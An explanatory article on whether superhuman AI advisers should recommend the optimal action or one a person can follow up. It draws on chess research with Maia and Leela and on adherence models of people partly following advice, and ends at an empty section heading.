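# Should a superhuman AI give the best advice or advice a person can follow?

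## What is the choice between the best advice and advice a person can follow?

An AI system that is better than people at some task can give them optimal advice or followable advice. Optimal advice is to take the action that would give the best result if every later step were also perfect. Followable advice is to take an action whose later steps the person can carry out, even if a stronger action exists. Often the same action is both. When they differ, the adviser's designer has to prefer one, and the right preference depends on who makes the later decisions. The question therefore matters most when decisions come in sequence. For example, a doctor who starts a treatment has to manage it for months, and a programmer who accepts a design has to maintain the code.

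### A chess player with one lifeline

In *The Divine Move Paradox & Thinking as a Species*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Christopher James Hart (2023) describes a chess game in which the player may ask an AI for the best move once. Most of the pieces are gone, the position is extremely hard, and the player believes there is a way to win. The player asks, and the AI names a move and says it is completely certain that the move is best. The move makes no sense to the player, who plays it anyway, doesn't understand the resulting position, and loses.

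The move was the best one for a player who would find the right continuation, but this player had no lifeline left to help find it.

Hart then asks what should have happened instead. The player could have ignored the AI and trusted instinct, but the win that the player saw may not have existed. The AI could have offered a lesser move that it predicted the player could understand and execute, but Hart adds that perhaps none of the moves the player could understand would have won. If the AI offered to advise on every later move in exchange for control of the rest of the game, would the player accept? Would the answer change if the player were a doctor or a military commander, with other people's lives at stake? That last question connects the puzzle to a wider dispute about who should be in control.

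Even when there is no winning move that the player understands, there may be one the player can follow. Hart's wording combines understanding a move with being able to follow it. An engine (a chess-playing program) might suggest a quiet king move that the player doesn't understand, after which the player's natural-looking replies all happen to work. The player would win without learning why. If there is no winning move the player can follow either, the player has to settle for a smaller result such as a draw, gamble on the optimal move, or hand over the later decisions.

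Hart also notes that a player who loses after taking the best move may conclude that the move was bad, when the fault was in their later play. Someone who learns only from results can gradually come to distrust good advice.

The post concludes, more broadly, that people will soon be unable to understand why the best decisions are best, and that they should plan for that gap instead of trying to prevent it. The chess story is not enough to support this conclusion. It assumes the AI is right, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a system that merely claims to be right. A forum commenter made a related objection, asking whether readers would accept the rule of an alien creature because it claimed to have superior judgement and human-friendly goals. Hart replied that the post did not propose handing control to the first system that manipulates people well enough.

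The story is realistic about chess, though. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) report in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that human players routinely adopt moves from engines and then find that they cannot follow them up. But in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), one well-timed move from a strong engine raised a weaker player's average score from 0.51 to between 0.66 and 0.71, although the weaker player was also a program.

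### Understanding advice, carrying it out and judging it

Hart's player cannot understand the reasons for the advice, carry out what follows from it, or judge whether it is right. Because the player lacks all three abilities at once, the story does not show that they are distinct, or that an adviser might supply one without the others. In ordinary life, a person can easily have some of them and lack the rest.

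A technician might tell a customer over the phone to hold down a button on the router for ten seconds. The customer does not need to know what the button does to follow this advice or to judge whether it worked. Anyone can hold down a button, and a minute later the customer can see whether the connection has come back.

A patient with a chronic illness may understand what the daily tablets are for and have good reason to think the prescription correct, yet still not keep to it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites the World Health Organization's observation that long-term adherence to therapy for chronic illnesses is as low as 50%. Adherence means how often a person does what an adviser recommends. The figure includes both patients who could not keep to the treatment and those who chose not to. The practical problem for an adviser is similar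 in both cases, because a plan that requires a tablet every day will not give its full benefit to someone who takes one every other day.

Suppose a mechanic recommends a new timing belt to a car owner, explaining that the old one has worn thin and will ruin the engine if it snaps. The owner understands the explanation and can pay for the work. But the owner cannot tell whether this particular belt has worn thin, and a dishonest mechanic would give the same explanation.

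People most often overlook the mechanic's case, because an explanation feels like evidence. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) uses a maze to show the difference between the two. An AI says whether a path exists from the entrance to the exit. Given only that answer, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This takes far less work than solving the maze, even though the person learns nothing about how the AI found the path. The check can confirm that a path exists but can't rule one out, because another path may work even if the highlighted one crosses a wall. The paper contrasts the maze with a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative and highlights the words that weighed most in its verdict. The highlighting shows part of how the program reached its verdict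 but gives the reader little help in deciding whether the verdict is correct.

Advice is comprehensible if the person can grasp the reasons for it. It is followable if the person can manage the later steps, with or without understanding the reasons. An answer is checkable if a weaker judge can test whether it is correct, even if that judge could never have found it. Researchers do not always distinguish these properties. Hamade and colleagues call a strong player's action interpretable if and only if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow up on it. By that standard, the unexplained king move is interpretable even though the player who benefits from it does not understand the reasons for it. The standard is useful and measurable, but it measures whether advice is followable rather than comprehensible.

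### Policy and value

Two terms from the mathematics of sequential decisions make the choice precise. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. No one needs to have the rule in mind. A chess player's habits amount to a policy, because someone who watched enough of the player's games could estimate how likely the player is to make each move in a given position. A doctor's usual practice is also a policy.

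The value of a position is the average result expected from it, given who makes the later decisions. Chess conventionally counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. V(s, π) is the value of position s when policy π makes the remaining moves. A position therefore has one value for a perfect player and another for each imperfect player, and these values also depend on the opponent's strength.

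Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that Hart's player can choose between two moves:

- The brilliant move leads to a position that a perfect player would always win, so its value under perfect play is 1. The player in question would win three games out of ten from there and lose the other seven, which gives a value of 0.3.
- The plain move leads to a position that two perfect players would draw, so its value under perfect play is 0.5. Against an opponent of similar strength, the same player would win five games out of ten from there, draw two and lose three. That gives 0.6.

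The brilliant move is twice as good when ranked by perfect play, but half as good when ranked by what this player will achieve. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the usual calculation of a best action assumes the decision maker will keep acting optimally, which people often don't. An adviser who can give only one recommendation should therefore choose the action with the highest value given how the person is likely to act afterwards.

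This calculation still gives an answer in Hart's hard case, because some move has the highest value for this player even if no move wins reliably. It measures only how well the player does afterwards, so the player may not be able to see the purpose of the highest-value move.

### What the adviser can do

An adviser that has found the best action can state it without explanation, state it and explain it, instead recommend the best action that the person can follow, or take over all the later decisions.

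A bare recommendation gives the person very little to judge it by. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! (2023)*, a paper on decision support, names two resources, which are outside information such as the system's accuracy figures and the person's own expertise. If the advice matches what the person already thought, they become more confident, perhaps wrongly. If it does not, they may think again, but they get no help in doing so. Hart's player was in this position and had already reached the limit of their expertise. A bare recommendation is still useful when a task ends with the action, such as answering a quiz question, because the person can easily follow the best answer and has no later steps to get wrong.

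An explanation might have saved the game if it had conveyed what to do against each of the opponent's replies. But Hamade and colleagues note that some chess moves may have no succinct explanation, since the reason for the move may be that a large number of variations happen to come out well. Fok and Weld are sceptical for a different reason. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. Their argument concerns single decisions. A sequence of decisions adds another difficulty, because a player who has understood one move must still find the next.

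Good human partners already take the third option and recommend something weaker that the person can handle. In a chess variant called hand and brain, one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the actual move. Hikaru Nakamura, a grandmaster, has said that when he names the piece for a weaker partner, he often picks suboptimal moves that suit the partner better. An AI that did the same would need to know fairly accurately what the person can handle. It would also give up whatever a stronger player could have gained from the better move.

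The remaining option is delegation, in which the AI makes the decisions itself instead of advising on them. In Hart's version the player still moves the pieces, but this is equivalent to delegation if the player always obeys. The AI's policy then chooses every later move, so in the invented example the brilliant move is worth 1 again and there is no reason to prefer the plain one. In the comments under the post, Hart compares the situation to Newtonian and relativistic physics. Each model is the better tool in some contexts, and someone who switches between them arbitrarily will add errors. Following one move from the AI with twenty from the player is a switch of that kind.

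Advice and delegation are hard to keep separate in practice, because people who keep the right to overrule an adviser use it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. They also cite a case in which overruling the tool helped. An algorithm at Alibaba, the Chinese retail company, recommended box sizes without allowing for items that fold or compress, and warehouse workers fitted some orders into smaller boxes. When a person has information that the AI lacks, delegating the decision leaves that information unused. Hart's story excludes this possibility by making the AI certain and correct.

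*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) gives other reasons why people will go on deciding things that an AI could decide better: long transitions, regulations that require human oversight of important decisions, and people's enjoyment of some of these activities for their own sake. People still play chess, for example, because they enjoy it.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from chess

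According to McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, chess programs were definitively stronger than any human player by 2005. DeepMind's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and go by playing against itself. Narayanan and colleagues (2026) treat the chess engine Stockfish as a reliable approximation of perfect play. Researchers can therefore say with confidence what the best advice would have been, which they can rarely do elsewhere.

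Researchers also have records of how people play. People played more than a billion games online in 2019 alone, and the platforms store each position, the move the player chose and how long the player took. Each player has a rating that measures skill, from beginners to world champions. Researchers can use these records to train programs that imitate players of a given strength, and can then estimate how a player of that strength would fare after different pieces of advice. In the terms used above, the engine provides the value of a position under perfect play, and the imitation program provides an estimate of its value for the person.

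Few other fields have both detailed records of human decisions and a reliable way to identify the best ones. A hospital may have detailed records of what doctors did, but it has no equivalent of Stockfish for identifying the best treatment. People can also disagree about what counts as a good outcome in medicine, which they cannot do about checkmate. Narayanan and colleagues list the focus on chess as one limitation of their work, and warn that models of human behaviour may be less faithful where data are scarcer.

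## When does following the best advice lead to a worse result?

Optimal advice leads to a worse result than weaker advice when the person has to make the later decisions and their mistakes after the optimal action will lose more than that action gained. It can also leave the person worse off than no advice. This can happen to someone who follows the advice exactly and then continues alone, or to someone who gets advice at every step but follows only part of it.

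### One recommendation, then silence

A chess engine scores a move by the value of the position it leads to, assuming both sides play perfectly from there. The usual symbol for such a score is Q. Q(s, a, π) is the average result when someone takes action a in situation s and policy π makes every later decision. If an action brings an immediate reward, Q adds that reward to the value of the next situation. Chess gives no reward until the game ends, so Q is just the value of the next position.

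Let π* stand for perfect play and πH for the person's own habits. A perfect player always chooses the move with the highest Q(s, a, π*), which is called the Bellman optimality condition. The equivalent condition usually doesn't hold for real people. Even when moves are scored by Q(s, a, πH), which already allows for the person's later mistakes, the move the person is inclined to play is often not the best one available. Narayanan and colleagues treat each such gap as an opportunity for an adviser.

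Their central result concerns an adviser that can speak at most once in a game, to a player who will accept the recommendation. The argument has four steps:

1. If the adviser stays silent in position s, the player continues by habit and can expect V(s, πH).
2. If the adviser recommends action a, the player takes it. No more advice will come, so πH makes every later move and the player can expect Q(s, a, πH).
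3. The gain from speaking is therefore Q(s, a, πH) − V(s, πH).
4. V(s, πH) is the same whatever the adviser recommends, so the best recommendation is the action with the highest Q(s, a, πH).

The engine's own score, Q(s, a, π*), does not appear in the argument, since it would matter only if a perfect player were going to finish the game.

The gain in step 3 can be negative. Take the invented position from the chess story, where the brilliant move is worth 0.3 to the player and the plain move 0.6. Suppose that without advice the player would choose the plain move half the time and a third move, worth 0.4, the other half. The player's expected result is then 0.5. Recommending the plain move adds 0.1, but recommending the brilliant move, the engine's favourite, takes away 0.2.

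The same formula implies that an adviser with one chance to speak should use it in the position where the best recommendation gains most. Anyone can find that position once the game is over, but during play the adviser has to decide whether to speak now or wait for a better opportunity that may never come. Narayanan and colleagues note that this is a standard mathematical problem called optimal stopping.

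For any action, the difference between Q(s, a, π*) and Q(s, a, πH) is the loss from the person's later mistakes. If this loss were the same for every action, the engine's ranking would also be the right ranking for the person. The engine's top-ranked action becomes the wrong recommendation when its loss exceeds another action's loss by more than its lead over that action in the engine's score. This tends to happen when the strongest line of play requires a long run of precise decisions and a slightly weaker one leaves room for mistakes. It cannot happen when the task ends with the action, because the person has no later decisions to make.

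The derivation is exact, but an adviser can only estimate πH and the values that follow from it. In Narayanan and colleagues' tests with human players, the rule helped weaker players but made no difference for the strongest.

### When the adviser keeps helping

Step 2 depends on the adviser giving no further advice. If more advice is coming, the player will not make every later move out of habit, and Q(s, a, πH) underestimates the value of lines of play that the adviser can help with.

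Another invented example shows how the answer changes. A player has to choose between two moves:

- Move A wins for certain if the player finds all five of the hard moves that must follow it. The player finds each one with probability 0.7, and a single failure loses the game.
- Move B wins 60% of the time at best. It needs only two follow-up moves, and the player finds each with probability 0.9. A failure again loses the game.

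Without further help, the player has a 16.8% chance of winning after A (0.7⁵) and a 48.6% chance after B (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). An adviser that speaks only once should therefore recommend B, although A is the better move under perfect play.

Now let the adviser supply the first few follow-up moves on whichever line the player enters, and let the player accept them all.

| Follow-up moves the adviser supplies | Chance of winning after A | Chance of winning after B |
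|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.8% | 48.6% |
| 1 | 24.0% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 34.3% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 5 | 100.0% | 60.0% |

Move B gives the player a better chance of winning unless the adviser supplies at least four of the five hard moves. An adviser that will supply only three should therefore still recommend B, even though it is the weaker move. Starting a difficult line is also risky when the help may not last. If the designer chose A expecting full support, but the support stops after two moves, the player wins 34.3% of the time, compared with 60% for B.

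The crossing point also depends on the player. Someone who found each hard move with probability 0.8 would do better with A from the third supplied move onwards. At a probability of about 0.87, A would be better even with no further help.

In a real game the calculation is harder than in the table, because the adviser's future advice isn't yet fixed. The correct score for a move is its value under the mixture of the player's and the adviser's moves that will follow. But that mixture depends on the adviser's plan for when to speak and what to recommend, which is what the designer is trying to choose. Narayanan and colleagues avoid this circularity by still using Q(s, a, πH) as an approximation. They argue this is reasonable when advice is rare, since the game then stays close to what the player would have done alone.

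They simulated full games to test how far the approximation holds. For simulated players rated 800, who are weak club players or beginners, advice based on the player's own prospects beat Stockfish's advice even when the adviser chose half of the moves. For simulated players rated 2400, who are very strong, it did better only when the adviser chose no more than about one move in twenty. With more frequent advice, Stockfish's moves gave better results at every rating. As the invented example suggests, the right advice gets closer to the optimal action as the adviser makes more of the later decisions and as the person gets better at making the rest.

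### When the person takes only some of the advice

So far the player has accepted every recommendation. In practice, a person may follow the advice at some steps and not at others, which changes the calculation even if advice is available at every step.

Suppose the adviser in the last example offers every follow-up move, and the player accepts each one with probability θ. When the player doesn't accept a move, they look for it themselves and find it as often as before. On line A, the player then gets each follow-up right with probability θ + 0.7(1 − θ). At θ = 0.5, the player wins 44% of the time after A and 54% after B. At θ = 0.8, the figures are 73% and 58%. The two lines give the same chance of winning when the player accepts about 63% of the advice.

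Grand-Clément and Pauphilet built a general model of this situation. The person has a habitual policy, and the adviser has a recommended policy. The policy that the person carries out is a mixture:

effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

The number θ is the person's adherence level. At θ = 0 they always act from habit, and at θ = 1 they follow every recommendation. In between, one can picture them following each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise acting from habit.

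It seems natural to expect that someone who follows 90% of a good plan will get most of its benefit. The paper's main example shows that the result can instead be worse than habit alone. The example has five states:

- The person starts in State 1 and can go to State 2 or State 3.
- State 2 pays a small bonus of 0.1. State 3 pays nothing.
- From State 2 or State 3 the person goes on to State 4 or State 5 and stays there for ever.
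- State 4 pays 1 in every period. State 5 pays nothing.

The person habitually goes from State 1 to State 3 and then to State 4. This route fortunately avoids State 2, from which the same habits would take them to State 5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet suggest a medical reading in which State 2 is a new treatment that the doctor isn't used to prescribing. Under the recommended plan, the person goes from State 1 to State 2 and then to State 4, collecting the bonus and still ending in the good state.

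The model also uses a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each period counts compared with the one before it. With a discount factor of 0.5, the rewards from State 4 are worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, for a total of 0.5. The bonus comes one period earlier and is worth 0.05. Following habit alone is therefore worth 0.50, and following the plan fully is worth 0.55.

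For a person who follows the plan only some of the time, the return is:

return = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

At θ = 0.9 this gives 0.455, which is less than the person would get without advice. Adherence has to exceed 0.95 for the plan to do better than habit.

The loss comes from people who end up in State 5, where neither the plan nor habit alone would have taken them. At 90% adherence, 9% of people accept the recommendation to enter State 2 and then fall back on habit, which takes them to State 5. Like Hart's player, they take an excellent first step and then cannot, or do not, continue as the adviser would. Another 9% ignore the first recommendation, go to State 3 as usual and then follow the adviser's recommendation there, which also leads to State 5 in the plan the paper analyses.

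A recommendation to go from State 3 to State 5 is plainly bad, but the plan is still optimal under full adherence because a person who always followed it would never reach State 3. A designer can easily fix this by recommending State 4 instead. The return then becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9), and the value of θ above which the plan beats habit falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

| Adherence level θ | Return from the original plan | Return from the repaired plan |
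|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 | 0.524 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The repair removes more than half of the worst loss in this example. This matters in practice because a system that assumes its user will obey may give careless advice in situations that only a disobedient user will reach. But at any adherence level between 0 and 0.9, the repaired plan still does worse than habit, and the best recommendation is for the person to carry on as before.

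In the table, both plans give worse results as adherence θ rises from 0 to 0.5. A training programme that persuaded people to follow half of the recommendations instead of none would therefore do harm, even though the plan is excellent.

### How large the loss can be

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from partly following the optimal plan has no upper limit. Their Proposition 4.1 shows that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, even 99%, and any amount of loss, there is a decision problem in which a person who follows the optimal plan at that level does worse than they would by habit alone, by at least that amount.

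The proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that distant periods count for almost as much as near ones. The bonus in State 2 is still worth only about 0.1, but the difference in value between staying for ever in State 4 and in State 5 grows without limit, and so does the loss from a lapse. The argument also works with the repaired plan, so it doesn't depend on the careless recommendation.

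The loss has no upper limit in units of reward, but habit also earns more and more as the discount factor rises. As a proportion of what habit would have earned, the loss in this family of examples approaches 18% at 90% adherence with the original plan and 9% with the repaired one. A longer chain of decisions in which any lapse ruins everything could take away nearly the whole return, as move A nearly did. The proposition shows that no level of adherence short of perfect is safe in every problem, but not how often real problems have this structure.

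The losses in the paper's simulations are more modest. In one simulation, a machine wears out in stages, and its operator can repair it or wait. If the operator's habit is never to repair it, the plan that is optimal under full adherence remains the best recommendation as long as adherence is at least 0.88. Below that level, the plan loses up to 13.34% compared with recommendations that account for the adherence level. If the operator already repairs the machine once it breaks down, the greatest loss is 4.01%.

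A second simulation follows a patient through five levels of illness, with a low, medium or high dose of a drug at each level. The optimal plan gives low doses to healthier patients and high doses to sicker ones. Ignoring partial adherence makes results up to 6.52% worse when doctors' habit is always to give a low dose, up to 0.97% worse when it is always a medium dose, and almost no worse when it is always a high dose. The loss from recommending the same optimal plan therefore depends on what doctors do when they don't follow it. Both simulations use simplified models from earlier research, so the percentages are not forecasts for real factories or hospitals.

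Several results in the paper describe when a designer can safely ignore this problem. Every decision problem has an adherence threshold below 1, and the optimal plan is still the right recommendation when adherence is above it. If a person's habits already achieve the best possible result from some situation, the adviser can recommend those habits there. If decisions don't affect the situations that follow, the best action is the best recommendation at every adherence level. A lapse still makes the result worse in that case, but it doesn't make earlier good advice harmful.

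An adviser that takes adherence into account never has to leave the person worse off than habit would, because it can always recommend what the person would have done anyway. The ordinary optimal plan lacks this guarantee. For the same reason, more adherence never lowers the return if the designer adjusts the plan to match. If the designer knows only a range for the adherence level, planning for the lowest level in that range gives the best protection against the worst case. All of these guarantees assume that the adviser has an accurate model of the task and of the person's habits.

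### Why the person sets the advice aside

The model treats every departure from the advice as random, whatever the reason for it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet chose this because an adviser often cannot observe why someone has overruled it. They note that the person may have information that the system lacks, have different goals, or simply prefer human judgement to a machine's.

A variation on the five-state example shows why the reason matters. Suppose State 5 gives a reward of 2 in every period instead of 0, and the plan stays the same. The plan is no longer optimal, because it sends people from State 2 to State 4 when State 5 would be better. A person acting on habit would go from State 2 to State 5, but would never enter State 2. Someone who follows the plan only some of the time can reach State 2 by following it and then go to State 5 out of habit. At 50% adherence the return is therefore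 0.775, compared with 0.55 for full adherence and 0.50 for habit alone.

This benefit can arise only because both policies are flawed. Within the model, departing from a plan that is optimal for the true problem cannot improve the result. Even in the favourable case, an adviser that knew what State 5 was worth would recommend State 2 and then State 5, and following that plan fully would return 1.05. The example supports letting people overrule an adviser whose knowledge is incomplete, but not one that is certain and correct, like the AI in Hart's story.

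Evidence from business suggests that people don't depart from advice at random. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested what a retailer of car replacement parts gained or lost by letting its merchants overrule a tool's recommendations. The merchants overrode most of the recommendations, which reduced profitability. They did worse than the tool on products whose sales were mature or in decline, but better on products whose sales were still growing. One likely explanation, from Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, is that the tool had little sales history for newer products, so the merchants' own knowledge was worth more.

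Profitability fell when merchants overruled the tool, compared with when they followed it. This comparison leaves out merchants who had no tool, so it does not show that good advice left anyone worse off than no advice. The effect also differed between products, which a single adherence level would hide. A retailer that looked only at the average would conclude that it should take away the merchants' discretion, but the results suggest that it should keep that discretion for growing products.

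When people choose whether to follow advice, recommending the best action can be a mistake, even for a single decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, use the example of a company that gives its managers an algorithm to help with hiring. The algorithm uses data about each applicant. The manager, who may have learned other things in an interview, makes the final choice.

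Suppose that 100 applicants look identical to an algorithm, and that 60 of them would be good workers. If the algorithm had to decide alone, it should hire them all, making 40 mistakes. But suppose a manager can recognise 45 of the good applicants and 5 of the bad ones in an interview, and follows the algorithm only for the other 50, of whom 15 are good and 35 are bad. If the algorithm recommends hiring, the manager makes 35 mistakes. If it recommends rejection, the manager still hires the 45 recognised good applicants and makes only 15 mistakes. The recommendation has to be right for the applicants for whom the manager will follow it, even if it is wrong for the group as a whole.

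This is consistent with Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's result about decisions that stand alone, because their model fixes the chance of compliance in advance, so it cannot depend on what the manager has noticed about a particular applicant. McLaughlin and Spiess tested the difference in an online experiment. Each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions, and different participants received recommendations from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm assumed that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. Participants who used it made better decisions than either unassisted participants or the best algorithm alone.

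McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 studies that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's help. People with help did best in only 16 of them. The count doesn't show why they didn't do best in the others, but in many of those studies the algorithm may have been so good that any human intervention made the results worse.

People's reasons for setting advice aside also affect how their lapses are spread over time, which can matter as much as the number of lapses. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula holds exactly for random lapses if each decision to comply is independent of earlier ones. Suppose instead that 90% of people always follow the original five-state plan and 10% never do. Measured adherence is still 90%, but nobody mixes the plan with habit, so nobody ends up in State 5. The average return rises from 0.455 to 0.545, which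 is better than habit. An organisation that knows only its overall adherence rate cannot tell whether everyone lapses occasionally or a few people never follow the plan.

Adherence can also change as people gain experience with the adviser. A person may come to trust good advice, but Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point to research by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which this learning fails. A doctor who decides against a biopsy never finds out what it would have shown, so the doctor sees how accurate the machine was only in cases where they ordered one. Even a rational decision maker may therefore never learn how good the machine is, and may keep overruling it some of the time. The adviser also has trouble learning about the person, because when its recommendation matches what the person would have done anyway, the person's choice doesn't show whether they followed the advice or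 ignored it.

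## How much is lost in chess when advice ignores the player's skill?

In a typical chess position, the loss from one badly fitted recommendation is small. In simulations by Narayanan and colleagues, it was just over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. The loss can be far larger when the engine's move and the move that suits the player lead to very different games. In such positions, the weakest human players in the same study did more than 35 points worse after the engine's move, while the strongest did equally well after either. The loss also builds up when a strong program and a weak partner share a whole game. Hamade and colleagues found that a program that allowed for its partner's mistakes scored about two thirds of the points against a stronger program that did not.

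Most of these figures come from games between programs, because researchers cannot ask people to play out the same position thousands of times. The figures therefore depend on how closely a program can imitate a weaker player.

### Maia, a program that predicts human moves

Chess sites have long offered weakened engines as opponents, usually by limiting how many moves ahead the engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether these engines play like weak people, and found that they make different mistakes. They gave 15 versions of Stockfish positions from human games and counted how often each version chose the move that the person had played. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of moves, and every one of them matched strong players better than weak ones. The strongest version was the best at predicting even weak players' moves.

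The same researchers built Maia, which uses the design of Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Leela learns to find the best move by playing against itself, while Maia learns from human games to predict the move a person would play. Maia has nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. It also estimates the player's chance of winning from a position, which an adviser needs to compare recommendations.

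The nine versions predicted between 46% and 53% of human moves, and each did best on players close to its own rating. They also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did, which matters because an adviser has to know where the player is likely to go wrong.

Later models are more accurate. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the original Maia's nine versions with one model that covers all skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third generation predicts 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia predicts 51.6%. It still misses many moves, partly because players of the same strength often choose different ones. An adviser can work with imperfect predictions, because it needs only an accurate estimate of how well the player will do from a position, averaged over the moves the player might choose.

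### Two games for a strong and a weak partner

Hamade and colleagues used Maia to test whether the best chess program is also the best partner. Each side in their games had a strong partner and a weak one. Both weak partners were the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100, who are in roughly the bottom fifth on the site that supplied the games. One side's strong partner was Leela, limited to a strength of about 3050, which is still superhuman, and the other side's was the program under test. Since the weak partners were identical, a score above 50% meant the program under test was a better partner than Leela.

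In the first game, a coin flip before every move decides which partner makes it, and the two cannot consult. If the strong partner starts a difficult plan, Maia may have to continue it. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over to the driver at any moment.

In the second game, hand and brain, the strong partner names the piece and Maia chooses the move. This is closer to ordinary advice, because the strong partner narrows the options and the weak one picks from the moves that remain.

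Hamade and colleagues built a compatible partner in three ways:

- The tree agent is Maia with a search added. It looks ahead as Leela does, but it assumes that everyone will play like Maia, and it judges the resulting positions by Maia's own estimates. It uses no strong engine at all.
- The look-ahead agent uses Leela to judge positions and Maia to predict moves. In the coin-flip game it takes five candidate moves and works out what would follow under each of the four possible results of the next two coin flips. It then plays the move with the highest average chance of winning. In the piece-naming game it averages over the moves that Maia is likely to make with each piece.
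- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia played as a team.

The table gives each program's score as a strong partner against the Leela team, and its score when it played Leela alone at ordinary chess.

| Strong partner | Coin-flip game | Piece-naming game | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
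| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (piece-naming version) |
| Maia itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The look-ahead agent's 14.0% is for its coin-flip version, because the other version only names pieces and cannot play alone. Another table in the paper gives slightly different piece-naming scores for two agents, 55.0% for look-ahead and 56.0% for attuned, but the overall result is the same.

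All three agents were much worse at chess than Leela but were better partners. Playing alone, the look-ahead agent scored 14% against Leela, which corresponds to a disadvantage of about 315 rating points under the standard rating formula. When each had a weak partner, it scored 66.5%, an advantage of about 120 points.

The last row of the table shows that Maia lost heavily in both games when paired with itself, the weakest and most similar partner it could have. This rules out the explanation that Leela was a bad partner only because it was so much stronger than Maia, since any weaker program would then have done better.

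A variant of the attuned agent shows the trade-off between strength and compatibility more directly. Hamade and colleagues trained it only on Leela's moves in the team games, not Maia's. It scored 36.5% against Leela at ordinary chess, nearly three times the standard version's score, but only 52% as a partner in the coin-flip game.

The piece-naming game also gives a rough measure of how much an adviser's benefit depends on fitting the advice to the player's skill. Against the Leela team, Maia scored 40% without a strong partner and 60% with the tree agent. With Leela naming the pieces, it would score 50%, since the two sides would be identical. Leela's advice therefore helped even though it ignored Maia's limits, but it improved the score by only half as much as the tree agent's did.

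### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

A compatible AI can win these games without making its own Maia play better, because the opposing team also has a Maia. A move that leads the opposing Maia into a mistake is worth as much as one that keeps the AI's own Maia out of trouble.

Hamade and colleagues measured each move by how far it lowered the mover's chance of winning, according to Leela. In the coin-flip games between the look-ahead agent and Leela, the agent's moves lost 1.37 points on average and Leela's lost 1.16, so the agent gave up about 0.2 points a move to be compatible with its partner, Maia. The agent's Maia lost 3.37 points a move, while Leela's Maia lost 4.21. That difference of 0.84 points is four times what the agent gave up.

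Three effects could produce that difference:

- **Tricking** means leading the opposing Maia into a mistake on its next move. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more straight after a move by the look-ahead agent than straight after a move by the agent's own Maia partner. The tree agent's figure was 0.54 and the attuned agent's 0.25. Leela showed no such effect.
- **Helping** means making the next move easier for one's own partner. The look-ahead agent saved its partner 1.88 points when the opposing Leela had moved in between, and 0.61 when the opposing Maia had. The tree agent helped less, and the attuned agent did not clearly help more than Leela did.
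- **Indirect effects** are those that appear later, even when neither strong partner has moved in the last two turns. On such moves the tree agent's partner lost 0.56 points less than Leela's partner, and the attuned agent's lost 0.37 less. The look-ahead agent had no benefit of this kind, as one would expect of a program that plans only two turns ahead.

The indirect effects come from the kinds of position an agent steers towards. In the games, Maia lost 4.85 points a move when facing the tree agent's moves and 3.60 when facing Leela's. When Hamade and colleagues had both programs move from the same positions, the 1.25-point gap shrank to about 0.3, so most of the tree agent's influence was already present in the position before it moved.

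For advice, helping matters more than tricking. A programmer who has to maintain a design benefits from advice that keeps the code manageable, and has no opponent to confuse. Hamade and colleagues built one version of the look-ahead agent that planned only to trick, which scored 62.5% in the coin-flip game, and another that planned only to help, which scored 57.0%. The 57.0% is the better guide to what an adviser could gain by leaving a person in situations they can handle. It is less than half as far above 50% as the headline result.

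The same caution applies to the tree agent's 60% in the piece-naming game. Its choice of piece made Maia's moves 0.2 points worse on average than the ones Maia would have chosen freely. The agent appears to have gained from the trouble its team's moves caused the other side. Only the look-ahead agent improved its partner's moves directly, by 0.3 points.

In this game, naming the right piece does harm when the partner can't find the move that makes it right. On about a fifth of turns, Leela named a piece that Maia would not have moved on its own, and Maia then played a different move with it from the one Leela would have played. On those turns, Maia lost about two points more than if it had chosen for itself. With the tree agent, this mismatch happened on 14% of turns.

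### When the partner is not the one expected

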